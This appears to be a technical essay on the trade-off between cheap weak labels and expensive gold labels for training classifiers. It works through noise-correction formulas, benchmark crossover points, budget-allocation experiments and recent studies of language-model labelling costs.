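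*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) derives bounds on the error for learning in general. In the worst case, flipping labels at rate r multiplies the upper bound by 1/(1 − 2r), so the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels, as in the averaging example. The lower bound, which limits what any method can achieve, is less severe and treats n noisy labels like (1 − 2r)n gold ones. For 10,000 labels at 30% noise, the upper bound corresponds to 1,600 gold labels and the lower bound to 4,000. The paper doesn't settle which bound is too loose in general, although the gap closes for some kinds of noise and loss.

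The company's rules label about 17,500 of its 20,000 reviews, and roughly 26% of those labels are wrong. If the mistakes were random, the weak labels would be about as useful as 4,000 gold ones. Yet Zhu and colleagues needed at most 20 gold labels to beat COSINE on this dataset. COSINE may not be the best way to use the weak labels, but a gap this large suggests that most of the harm comes from systematic mistakes.

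The simple model can include both kinds of mistake. If the weak labels are worth N gold labels after allowing for random noise, their error is e₀ + b + c/N, and the crossover satisfies

1/n* = b/c + 1/N

With b/c = 1/100 and N = 1,600, the crossover is at 94 gold labels. Collecting unlimited weak labels would raise it only to 100. Without systematic mistakes, it would be 1,600.

Random mistakes also do less damage when there are many classes. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) measures how much of the information in a set of labels they destroy. For K equally common classes, and mistakes that are equally likely to fall on any wrong class, the share lost is

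[−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) + r log₂(K − 1)] / log₂ K

At an error rate of 30%, this comes to 88% with two classes, 55% with ten and 44% with 77. A label that is right 70% of the time is much more informative when a random guess would be right 1.3% of the time than when it would be right half the time. Real rules probably confuse similar classes more often than unrelated ones, so the benefit of having many classes will usually be smaller than in these figures.

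### Correcting the loss when the error rates are known

The noise-corrected loss in the first section adjusts the model's prediction before comparing it with the weak label. Another version adjusts the loss itself. Let σ₊ be the share of positive reviews that the rules mislabel, and σ₋ the share of negative reviews. Let ℓ₊ be the model's loss on a review if its true label is positive, and ℓ₋ the loss if it is negative. When the weak label is positive, training uses

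[(1 − σ₋)ℓ₊ − σ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − σ₊ − σ₋)

and when the weak label is negative, it uses

[(1 − σ₊)ℓ₋ − σ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − σ₊ − σ₋)

With the earlier figures of σ₊ = 0.1 and σ₋ = 0.3, a positive review has a 90% chance of the first loss and a 10% chance of the second. Its average loss is

0.9 × (0.7ℓ₊ − 0.1ℓ₋)/0.6 + 0.1 × (0.9ℓ₋ − 0.3ℓ₊)/0.6 = ℓ₊

which is exactly the loss that a gold label would have given. The same holds for negative reviews, so on average the weak labels no longer mislead the model.

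This correction makes training noisier. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong answer a loss of 1, the corrected loss in this example ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, twice as wide as the original range. With symmetric noise, the range is 1/(1 − 2r) times as wide, the same factor by which van Rooyen and Williamson's guarantee gets worse.

With symmetric noise, the corrected 0–1 loss (0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one) also simplifies to (ℓ − r)/(1 − 2r), where ℓ is the uncorrected loss on the weak label. Subtracting a constant and rescaling doesn't change which classifier has the lowest average loss, so correction can't improve the choice of classifier under this loss. Correction may still make a difference with the smoother losses used to train neural networks, but the example shows that correcting random noise isn't necessarily better than ignoring it.

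### Why weak labels alone don't reveal the error rates

To use the corrected loss, the company has to know σ₊ and σ₋. Suppose it groups similar reviews and finds that the share labelled positive ranges from 30% in one group to 90% in another. One explanation is that the first group is entirely negative, the second is entirely positive, and the rules mislabel 30% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones. Another is that the rules make no mistakes and both groups are mixed. The company would see the same weak labels in either case, so it can't determine σ₊ and σ₋ from those labels alone.

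*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) gets a unique answer by assuming that every class has some prototypes, examples that clearly belong to it. The company could then treat the extreme groups as pure and read the 30% and 10% directly from them. The assumption is plausible for film reviews, because some are unmistakably hostile, but harder to defend for a task where even experts find every case debatable.

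Several weak labels for the same example can also help. If two rules both vote on a set of reviews, the company observes how often each of the four combinations of votes occurs. These four shares add up to 1, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the true share of positive reviews and two error rates for each rule. With three rules, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns, so a solution is possible.

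*InstanT* (2023) states a general version of this result, in which three informative noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates. "Informative" means the table of error rates can be inverted, so different mixes of true classes always produce different mixes of weak labels. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops this condition but needs more labels per example.

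The counting argument, by which the company's five rules would be enough, assumes that the rules make their mistakes independently once the true class is fixed. Two rules that respond to similar phrases will tend to be wrong about the same reviews, and their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are. The error rates may also differ from one review to the next. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use some clean labels in *CleanRM* to estimate such rates because they consider them "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone".

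The company can estimate the rules' average error rates directly from its expert's 100 labels. If 50 of those reviews are negative and the rules mislabel 30% of them, the standard error of that 30% estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The correction method would then use the same 100 gold labels as the baseline.

### Why refined labels can stay wrong

The company could relabel the reviews without knowing the error rates, by showing a strong language model some rule-labelled reviews and asking it to relabel the rest. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) call this method label refinement. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, they prove that under their assumptions the refined labels remain biased however many weakly labelled examples there are.

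Their analysis treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, called latent concepts. For the company, one concept might be ordinary sentiment, and another its own convention of counting lukewarm reviews as negative. The model infers from the weak labels which concept applies, then labels the review accordingly. The probability that it gives review x the label y is

Σₖ p(y | x, k) q̂(k | x)

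where p(y | x, k) is the probability of that label under concept k, and q̂(k | x) is the weight the model gives to the concept after seeing the weak labels. If the weight is wrong, the refined labels will generally be wrong in the same way.

Suppose that, given the rule-labelled examples, the model puts 80% of its weight on the company's convention and 20% on ordinary sentiment. If the two concepts give opposite labels to a lukewarm review, the model will mislabel such reviews 20% of the time. Relabelling a million reviews wouldn't change that rate, so the error belongs in b.

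Refinement can still remove much of the bias. When the strong model corrects one weak label at a time, the weight on a wrong concept shrinks at least as fast as exp(−aΔ²), where a is a constant and Δ is the gap between the weak teacher's answer and the answer the strong model would predict from it under that concept. A large gap therefore rules out a wrong concept quickly. But if the weak teacher has a bias that the strong model doesn't predict, the gap may also be large for the right concept, and refinement will then suppress the right answer.

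Somerstep and colleagues prove a similar result for training directly on the weak labels. They also describe a procedure that does converge on the right answer. It estimates each concept separately and matches the weak teacher's concepts to the strong model's. They consider this method idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

A toy experiment also tested the methods by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of four smaller models. Training on those answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement kept its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while a simplified version of the idealised procedure kept its accuracy and transferred the persona.

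Somerstep and colleagues cite other theoretical work that starts from different assumptions and reaches more favourable conclusions about weak training. Their own theory also doesn't give the size of the bias on an ordinary classification task, and the crossover depends on that size.

### Crossovers on harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured crossovers directly on their harder benchmark, BoxWRENCH, whose tasks have more classes, more uneven class sizes or more specialised text than the older tasks. They used Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes, and Amazon31, which sorts reviews into 31 product categories. They also used Claude9, where the task is to identify whether a sentence from a website's terms of service contains one of eight kinds of potentially unfair term under EU consumer law, and MASSIVE18, which sorts commands to voice assistants into 18 kinds.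 BoxWRENCH also includes ChemProt, one of the older tasks, with new rules.

On both Banking77 and Amazon31, it took more than 1,000 gold labels to catch up with weak labels, compared with fewer than 200 on most of the older tasks. A total of 1,000 is about 13 per class on Banking77 and 32 on Amazon31. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary classification tasks mostly needed no more than 10 per class, so the number of classes could explain much of the higher total on Banking77. But the Banking77 validation set, which supplied the gold labels, has only 1,000 examples, so the true figure may be well above that.

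The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on three of the tasks. Each cell shows the number of gold labels, then the gold-only score and the weak-then-gold score. Scores for ChemProt and MASSIVE18 are accuracy. Scores for Claude9 are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Claude9, 9 classes | ChemProt, 10 classes | MASSIVE18, 18 classes |
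|---|---|---|
| 12 labels: 10.9 / 15.3 | 100 labels: 50.4 / 62.5 | 127 labels: 75.3 / 81.1 |
| 25 labels: 12.3 / 17.5 | 200 labels: 58.5 / 68.5 | 254 labels: 82.0 / 84.5 |
| 50 labels: 16.5 / 34.5 | 401 labels: 68.4 / 72.6 | 508 labels: 85.5 / 86.3 |
| 100 labels: 25.3 / 48.3 | 803 labels: 77.3 / 77.8 | 1,016 labels: 88.3 / 88.2 |
| 200 labels: 34.7 / 58.2 | 1,607 labels: 81.6 / 82.0 | 2,033 labels: 89.8 / 89.9 |

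Weak labels helped most on Claude9, where the gold-only baseline didn't catch up even with all 200 available gold labels. The paper's text gives the remaining gap as 5%, but the scores in its table are 34.7 and 58.2, a gap of 23.5 points. The standard deviations are 2.0 and 3.6 points, so variation between runs can't explain that gap.

Class imbalance explains a lot of the difference. More than 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 random sentences include fewer than 20 from the other eight classes together, or two or three of each. With 12 labels, the baseline scores 10.9, about what a model would get by putting every sentence in the largest class, with an F1 score near 100 on that class and 0 on the other eight. A law graduate student wrote the rules, and each one can pick out a rare kind of term wherever the matching wording appears in the 5,469 training sentences.

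An expert could use the same keywords to find likely examples of each rare term, and label those instead of random sentences. This baseline would still use only gold labels, and the better sampling might close much of the gap.

### Reading a crossover of 1,000 labels

The ChemProt results suggest that the rules were worth far fewer than 1,000 gold labels, despite a crossover at 1,000. Weak-then-gold training scored 68.5 with 200 gold labels and the baseline scored 68.4 with 401, so the rules were worth about 200 gold labels at that point. Interpolating between the other scores puts their value at roughly 160 to 190 labels when there are 100 or 401 gold ones. By the same method, the MASSIVE18 rules were worth roughly 100 to 180.

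The simple model predicts something like this. The value n* = c/b compares the gold-only baseline with a model that uses only weak labels, but weak-then-gold training uses both. Treat the two sources as independent estimates whose squared errors, beyond e₀, are c/n and b. The best weighted average of them has an error of

e₀ + c/(n + n*)

so the weak labels act like a fixed supply of n* extra gold labels. With c = 5 and n* = 100, they cut the excess error from 5 points to 2.5 when the company has 100 gold labels. With 1,000 gold labels they cut it only from 0.5 points to 0.45. The two curves never meet in this model, but an experiment would report a crossover once the gap became smaller than the noise. A measured crossover therefore depends partly on the size of the test set and the number of runs, and can be several times the number of gold labels that the rules replace.

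Claude9 fits this pattern of a fixed supply less well. The gap between the two curves widened with every increase in gold labels, perhaps because the model needed a few gold examples of the rare classes before it could make good use of what it had learned from the rules.

### Better rules and better corrections

ChemProt shows how much depends on the quality of the rules. Its original rules looked only for keywords. They covered 86% of the test examples and labeled 55% of those correctly. Zhang and colleagues changed some of the keywords and made seven rules account for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text. They also consulted a neuroscience PhD student about the subject matter. The new rules covered 81% of the examples and labeled 63% of those correctly.

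This doubled the crossover point, measured by F1, from about 800 gold labels to about 1,600. The improvement in accuracy was smaller, and in the table above the two methods are already within half a point of each other at 803 labels. Older benchmarks may therefore understate what good rules can do. A company that can get better rules from a specialist has to decide whether the specialist's time is better spent writing rules or labeling examples.

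The results give much less support to correction methods. By default, Zhang and colleagues combined the rules by majority vote before weak-then-gold training. The correction methods COSINE and ARS2 did not consistently improve on this, and neither did more elaborate ways of combining the rules, which try to estimate how reliable each rule is. One of these, FlyingSquid, removed almost all the benefit of weak labels on Claude9, scoring 35.2 with 200 gold labels, compared with 58.2 for majority vote and 34.7 with no weak labels. So BoxWRENCH is mainly evidence that weak labels can be worth collecting for hard tasks, and that weak-then-gold training is a good way to use them.

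### Using the same rules in other languages

Rules can be reused after the first task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MASSIVE, a dataset of commands in 52 languages. They machine-translated Chinese and Japanese commands into English, labeled them with the existing English rules, and trained Chinese and Japanese models on the original commands with those labels. Without any new rules, it still took more than 1,000 gold labels to catch up with the weak labels in both languages. Labeling the translations worked about as well as copying the weak labels from the matching English examples.

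For Norwegian, they assumed that only a fifth of the commands were available. They labelled those the same way and filled in the rest by translating weakly labelled English commands. The crossover rose above 1,500 gold labels. This is probably the study's strongest case for weak labels, because a smaller language is likely to have fewer annotators and a less capable pretrained model.

Gold labels in one language can also be used for another. Zhang and colleagues tried translating the test commands into English and classifying them with an English model trained on gold labels, which did worse than training a model for each language. Their three approaches don't include the more obvious alternative of translating the English training commands into Norwegian and fine-tuning the Norwegian model on them with their gold labels. If a company already has 1,000 gold labels in English, a fair comparison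 for Norwegian should start with those rather than with none.

### Gold labels that went into the rules

The label counts in BoxWRENCH leave out the examples that people studied before writing the rules. The development set for Claude9 had 24 correctly labelled examples, and those for Amazon31, Banking77 and MASSIVE18 had 250 each. Under the accounting rule in the first section, these examples count towards the total.

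On MASSIVE18, counting the 250 gold labels used for the rules reverses the result, because the rules required more gold labels than they replaced. Weak-then-gold training scored 81.1 with 127 other gold labels, or 377 in all, while the baseline scored 82.0 with 254. At the next step, weak-then-gold training scored 84.5 with 504 gold labels in all, while the baseline scored 85.5 with 508.

The company could get more out of the 250 examples by fine-tuning on them as well. With about 508 gold labels serving both purposes, weak-then-gold training would score around 86.3, going by the table, which is 0.8 points above the baseline. That gain is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation at that size, 1.0 points, so the rules would bring little measurable benefit.

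On Claude9, using the rules still gives better results after the same adjustment. Weak-then-gold training scored 48.3 with 124 gold labels in total, while the baseline scored 34.7 with 200. For Banking77 and Amazon31, adding 250 labels to the weak-then-gold total would lower the crossover point, but the published crossover figures don't show by how much.

Counting labels leaves out the time spent on the rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes writing, testing and debugging labelling functions as slow and expensive. Writing rules for 77 classes takes substantial time, and someone who spent that time labelling instead would have more gold labels.

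### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa and other BERT-type models, including versions pretrained on legal and scientific text. They suggest testing newer models and note that more careful tuning might improve the weakly supervised results. A current language model would probably lower c on most of these tasks, given that GPT-4o reached 80.8% on Banking77 with only 77 examples in its prompt. Claude9 may be less affected if the hard part is learning how its annotators separated fair from unfair terms.

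*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rerun with a newer model. Its system, EXPONA, uses GPT-4.1 to write simple rules from a description of the task. It also trains small classifiers on a small set of gold labels, some using word frequencies and others using the outputs of a frozen BERT. It then discards the less accurate of these labelling functions and combines the votes of the rest.

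The gold-only baseline is a small neural network trained on the same gold labels. Lam and colleagues also tested Alchemist and DataSculpt, two earlier systems in which a language model writes the rules. The table gives each method's average F1 score across classes, weighted by class size and multiplied by the share of examples the method labels.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Gold-only network | Alchemist | DataSculpt | EXPONA |
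|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comment spam | 18 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 | 84.8 |
| Text-message spam | 77 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 |
| Financial text | 87 | 47.8 | 57.0 | 27.5 | 62.3 |
| ChemProt | 241 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 45.5 |
| IMDb reviews | 375 | 71.5 | 76.7 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| Clickbait headlines | 480 | 93.1 | 53.0 | 40.3 | 95.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 570 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 37.1 | 86.5 |
| News topics | 1,800 | 80.8 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 87.1 |

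EXPONA beat the gold-only network on all eight datasets, by 1.2 to 14.5 points. The gold-only network beat Alchemist on five datasets and DataSculpt on all eight. Part of EXPONA's advantage may come from the classifiers it trains on the gold labels. It can use up to 20 labelling functions of each of three kinds, and two of those kinds are such classifiers. A gold-only baseline could also combine 40 of these classifiers, without any rules.

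The single network is also a weak baseline. It scored 71.5 on IMDb with 375 labels, well below the score of Buckmann and Hill's Llama 2 probe on film reviews with 100. On ChemProt, Zhang and colleagues' gold-only model reached 58.5% accuracy with 200 labels, well above EXPONA's 45.5 with 241, although the two studies use different measures. Lam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rules but did not compare EXPONA with GPT-4.1 classifying the texts itself, with the gold labels in its prompt. That comparison would show whether the rules improve on GPT-4.1's own classifications.

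## Experiments that put a price on each kind of label

Crossover points are given as numbers of gold labels, so a company working to a budget also has to consider price, since one expert label may cost as much as ten or a hundred weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assigned a price to each kind and looked for the combination of labels that gave the most accurate model for the money. They were interested in supervising AI systems on work that is very expensive to check, such as finding security flaws in complex software, but they ran the experiments on ordinary language tasks with known answers.

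### Prices, models and tasks

The tasks are yes-or-no versions of standard benchmarks, mostly reading and common-sense questions. The test sets are balanced, so guessing scores 50%. The strong model is Llama-3 8B, and the weak teacher is Qwen-1.5 0.5B, fine-tuned on the same task.

Mallen and Belrose use fictitious dollars, pricing a gold label at $1 and a weak label at $0.50, $0.10 or $0.01. They expect real gold labels to cost orders of magnitude more in the cases they care about. Only the ratio between the two prices matters, so a budget of $257 is enough to buy 257 gold labels, whatever they really cost.

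The main method fine-tunes a model on weak labels and then on gold labels, using LoRA and a new classification head. Each phase uses early stopping on a validation set, whose labels count toward the budget. If the whole budget is spent on one kind of label, the other phase is skipped, so the comparison includes both the gold-only baseline and weak-only fine-tuning.

### Three regimes

With weak labels at $0.10, and averaging over five tasks, the best purchase changed with the budget:

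- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels (the quantity-dominant regime).
- At $256 to $512, it was best to buy a large number of weak labels and some gold ones (the mixed regime).
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only gold labels (the quality-dominant regime).

Mallen and Belrose explain this by how close each budget comes to fully training the model. With $64, the company can't afford enough labels of either kind, so it does best buying weak labels, which it can get more of. With a few hundred dollars, it can buy enough weak labels that another one adds little, so the next dollar is better spent on gold labels. With more than $1,000, it can buy enough gold labels to do without weak ones. With a better teacher, Qwen-1.5 4B, the mixed regime was less pronounced because weak labels alone were more effective.

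The simple model in the previous section predicts something similar. Suppose a weak label costs p gold labels and is worth v gold labels after allowing for random mistakes, while systematic mistakes limit the value of any number of weak labels to n* gold ones. Then w weak labels are worth

1 / (1/n* + 1/(vw))

gold labels. Subtracting their cost, pw, and finding the maximum gives the best number to buy:

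w = (n*/v)(√(v/p) − 1)

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. With p = 0.1, v = 0.36 (the value of a label with a 20% chance of being flipped) and n* = 300, the company should buy about 750 weak labels for $75. If it has less than $75, it should buy only weak labels, and if it has more, it should spend the rest on gold labels. If a weak label costs more than it is worth (p > v), the company should buy none.

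In this model, those 750 weak labels are equivalent to about 142 gold labels at any budget. At $1,000, the net gain of 67 gold labels is less than 7% of the total. The quality-dominant regime, like a measured crossover, may therefore only mark the point where the benefit of weak labels becomes too small to detect.

### Accuracy at each budget

The next table gives percentage accuracy with weak labels at $0.10, averaged over three of the tasks (HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA). Each accuracy is the highest that any purchase within the budget achieved. The last two rows describe the purchase behind the first row.

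| | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-then-gold training | – | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| With a two-example prompt | – | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| With a confidence loss | – | 59 | 69 | 76 | 82 | 86 |
| With uncertainty sampling | – | 60 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Prompt alone, no training | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Weak share of labels | – | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
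| Weak share of spending | – | 100% | 100% | 47% | 4% | 0% |

Weak labels' share of the label count overstates their importance, because a weak label costs $0.10 and a gold label costs $1. At $1,025, 30% of the labels the company buys are weak, but they account for only about 4% of the spending ($3 of every $73). That purchase is close to the gold-only one that was best at $1,024 on the five-task average. At $257, weak labels make up 90% of the labels and about half of the spending.

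The table doesn't show gold-only results at the smaller budgets, but the results for weak labels at $0.50 provide some of them. At that price, the best use of $257 with the two-example prompt was to buy only gold labels, which gave 73%. When weak labels cost $0.10, a mix of weak and gold labels gave 77%. This 4-point advantage is uncertain because the gold-only figure has a standard deviation of 10 points. At $1,025, the mix led by 1 point with the prompt (84% against 83%) and by 2 points without it (82% against 80%).

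Weak labels made a large difference only at the smallest budgets. With a $65 budget and weak labels at $0.50 each, no way of spending the money scored above 59%, so 65 gold labels can't have either. The same $65 spent on weak labels at $0.10 each gave 75%. Cutting the price of weak labels further, to $0.01, didn't change any result at budgets of $257 or above.

### Prompts, confidence and the choice of examples

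Adding two solved examples to every input before fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 points with a $65 labeling budget, and never lowered it. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient to the model. The quality of the training labels mattered a great deal, but using gold rather than weak labels for the examples in the prompt made little difference.

Prompting without any training reached only 58%, though it was still the best method at $5, where the other methods had too few labels to train on. This figure underestimates what a prompt can do, because the model was an untuned base model and the classes were called "0" and "1". Those names carry none of the meaning that made "great" and "terrible" so useful on film reviews. Mallen and Belrose wanted methods that would also work on tasks unlike ordinary text, which is a reason to avoid natural label words, but a company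 sorting reviews can use them.

The confidence loss is the closest thing in the experiment to weak-label correction. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to help a strong model keep its own predictions rather than learn a weak teacher's mistakes. It was never more than a point better than ordinary weak-then-gold training at any of the three prices, and it was often a point worse. The loss depends on batch size, which memory limits kept to eight, so a larger batch might have helped.

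With uncertainty sampling, the model trains on the weak labels and predicts the unlabelled examples, and the expert then labels those with predictions closest to 50%. This gave the highest score at $257, though its 2-point lead is within the variation between runs. The expert also has to wait for the first phase of training to finish. The invented prices leave out this delay and the limited number of labels that a source can produce, both of which *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) counts as drawbacks in themselves.

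### Larger models

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, to test whether the regimes depend on model size. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were right 70.2% of the time. Each again cost a tenth as much as a gold label.

Neither 256 nor 1,024 gold labels reliably elicited what Llama-3 8B knew, but the same numbers elicited most of what Llama-3 70B knew, so the larger model reached the gold-only regime at a lower budget. GPT-4o-mini was in that regime at every budget. Fine-tuning it on 10 examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, was enough for an accuracy of 0.92.

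Mallen and Belrose offer several explanations for GPT-4o-mini's result. The model may be large, or OpenAI's service may use better training settings. Post-training may also have made answers to exam questions especially easy to elicit. In addition, GPT-4o-mini answered with its existing scores for "Yes" and "No", while the Llama models had to learn a new, randomly initialized head.

The last explanation affects the whole study, because every fine-tuned Llama model in the table above used a new head. In earlier experiments with RoBERTa, a new head needed many more labels than the existing vocabulary layer. A gold-only baseline that kept the vocabulary layer would probably learn faster, and the mixed regime would end at a smaller budget. The comparison between the two Llama models is fairer, since both used a new head, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

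### The price of the weak teacher

Mallen and Belrose trained each weak teacher on 8,000 gold labels. At $1 each, those labels would cost $8,000, almost twice the largest budget in the table. None of the budgets includes this cost.

Weak labels priced at $0.10 or $0.01 could not cover the teacher's $8,000 cost, because that would take 80,000 or 800,000 labels respectively, and the pool holds at most 58,500 examples. At $0.50, 16,000 labels would cover it, but weak labels were of little use at that price.

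Anyone who had those 8,000 gold labels could also fine-tune Llama-3 8B on them. At budgets up to $4,097, spending everything on gold labels already gave the highest accuracy in the table. By the accounting rule in the first section, the gold-only baseline is therefore best at every budget in this experiment.

The prices can be defended if the small model stands in for another cheap labeller, such as a person without specialist training, whom the company would not pay to train. But its mistakes may not be realistic, because a model trained on 8,000 correct answers may make different mistakes from a hurried amateur. The pool also includes those 8,000 training examples, which the small model probably labels more accurately than the rest.

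Testing only yes-or-no tasks also favours gold labels, because weak labels tend to be more useful when there are many classes. Judging by the crossovers on BoxWRENCH, the mixed regime would probably extend to much larger budgets on a task with 77 classes.

### A budget of $1,000

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, reports that in 2026 a human judgement of which of two answers is better cost from about $1 to more than $10, while a judgement from a leading AI model cost less than a cent.

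Suppose the company has $1,000, its expert charges $5 per gold label, and a language model produces weak labels for $0.01 each. A weak label then costs 0.002 times as much as a gold label. If the company buys only gold labels, it gets 200.

On a hard task with n* = 300 and v = 0.36, the company should, by the formula above, buy about 10,300 weak labels for $103. These are equivalent to about 278 gold labels. The remaining $897 buys 179 gold labels, which brings the total to the equivalent of 457, more than twice what the company would have without the language model.

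On film reviews, where Zhu and colleagues' baseline overtook COSINE with at most 20 gold labels, n* is closer to 20. By the formula, the company should then buy about 690 weak labels for $7. These are worth 18 or 19 gold labels and bring the total to the equivalent of about 217. The weak labels are still good value, but they hardly change the result. If the company has to spend $250 on 50 expert labels to check the language model's labels, and doesn't also train on them, it ends up worse off than if it hadn't used the language model.

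A language model that labels training examples for a cent each can also classify new reviews at the same price. Training a separate classifier on its labels makes sense if a company has millions of reviews or can't send them to an outside service.

These sums depend heavily on v, which can be estimated from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026). Khan and Misri fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model to route support messages and make similar decisions, using up to 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model. Accuracy was 86.9% with all the examples and 84.8% with half of them. They then changed some of the labels in the full set.

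When 20% of the labels were wrong at random, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, to about the level that 1,150 clean examples would give, so each label was worth about 0.4 clean ones. When the same share was wrong in a consistent way, with each of those answers replaced by the one most easily confused with it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, to the level of a model trained on 564 clean examples, so each label was worth about 0.2 clean ones. Labels with consistent mistakes would be worth buying only if they cost less than a fifth as much as clean ones. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and even the clean labels came from a language model.

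### Newer studies with real prices

For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) bought labels from both crowd workers and GPT-5.2 for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, which gave 24,774 training labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on each set of labels and tested them against the majority vote of several crowd workers.

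The GPT-5.2 labels gave better results than the human labels on three of the four models, by 2.4 to 4.5 points of macro-F1, and worse results on the fourth, by 2.2 points. But when both sources labelled the same 3,800 comments, the GPT-5.2 labels were about as good on three models and 3.4 points better on the other. The human training labels barely qualify as gold labels, because each was one crowd worker's opinion on a subject where crowd workers often disagreed. The study shows that cheaper GPT-5.2 labels of similar quality can replace cheap crowd labels, but it doesn't test how well a few hundred expert labels would work.

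The low price also depended on a good prompt. GPT-5.2 did best when asked two questions: whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When GPT-5.2 was asked a single overall question instead, models trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 1.8 to 5.0 points lower. Models trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to find by reviewing only the uncertain cases.

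In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), models trained on 1,497 human labels beat models trained on 11,451 language-model labels by 1.1 to 2.3 points of F1. The language model's labels cost less than $0.70 in total, not counting the cost of labelling the 1,000 tweets used to compare three candidate teachers. At the price that Hakimi and colleagues paid, the human labels would have cost about $124, so whether they were the better purchase depends on how much a point or two of F1 is worth.

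In accounting, where human labels require expertise, training on human labels and training on language models' labels gave results too close to tell apart. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs with training on 4,930 pairs that several language models labelled unanimously. The human labels did slightly better on regulations seen in training and the language models' labels did better on new ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped throughout.

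The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that, for fine-tuning on up to about 100 examples, human-labelled and machine-generated examples were about equally useful. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human examples but began to level off with generated ones. Systematic faults in the generated examples could explain this, because such faults would matter little while the model still has a lot to learn.

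In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had the largest budgets, spending between $100 and $13,000 on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They used the pairs to train three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to write helpful replies or summaries. A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, based on earlier crowd work. A synthetic pair, with answers written by one language model and judged by another, cost 1 or 2 cents. They measured success by how often a third language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

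Synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. On helpfulness, human pairs helped little up to $1,000, which bought only 769 of them, but at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result on two of the three models. On summaries, human pairs never caught up. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the best synthetic result was a 72% win rate, against 59% for $13,000 of human pairs.

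This reverses the usual order, in which the expensive labels win once the budget is large enough. The evaluation may be part of the reason. One language model judged the final answers and another chose the better answer in each synthetic pair, so the two may share biases that people don't have. However, the final judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The synthetic and human pairs also contained different answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of label quality from other differences between the datasets.

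Banerjee and colleagues also tested mixtures with a budget of $13,000 and spent 95 to 99% of it on human pairs. On average, almost none of the mixtures beat the better of the two pure sources. This seems to contradict Mallen and Belrose's mixed regime, but that regime appeared at far smaller budgets. Banerjee and colleagues also combined the two kinds of data in the same training run. They did not test training on weak labels first and gold labels second, which Zhu and colleagues had found usually works better.

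A company that buys both kinds of label may not need to find the exact best split. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines a related choice, between paying for examples to imitate and paying for feedback used in reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2 to 10% of the best result, and the range was wider for larger models. Results on small models were also a good guide to which splits would work for large ones, so a company could test a few splits cheaply on small models before spending most of its money.

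## Whether recent correction methods are tested against their own gold labels

To work out a crossover point or a budget for a new correction method, the company has to know how well the method's gold labels would do on their own. Four papers from 2026 correct or select weak labels for language models, but none of them includes a gold-only baseline in its main results. Three of the methods use gold labels to train or calibrate part of the pipeline. The fourth paper uses gold labels to choose the annotators it tests its method on. Any of these methods might beat the gold-only baseline, but the published results don't show whether it does.

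### A gold ceiling and a gold-only arm

Many papers report a model trained on gold labels, but usually on far more of them than a user of the method would have. Suppose a method uses the company's 20,000 rule-labelled reviews and 100 gold labels. A full-data gold ceiling is a model trained on correct labels for all 20,000 reviews. It shows roughly how much the company could gain by removing every error, but the company can't train it with only 100 gold labels. A gold-only arm is a model trained on those 100 labels, which the company could use instead of the correction method.

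Researchers often report what share of the possible gain a method recovers:

recovery = (method − start) / (ceiling − start)

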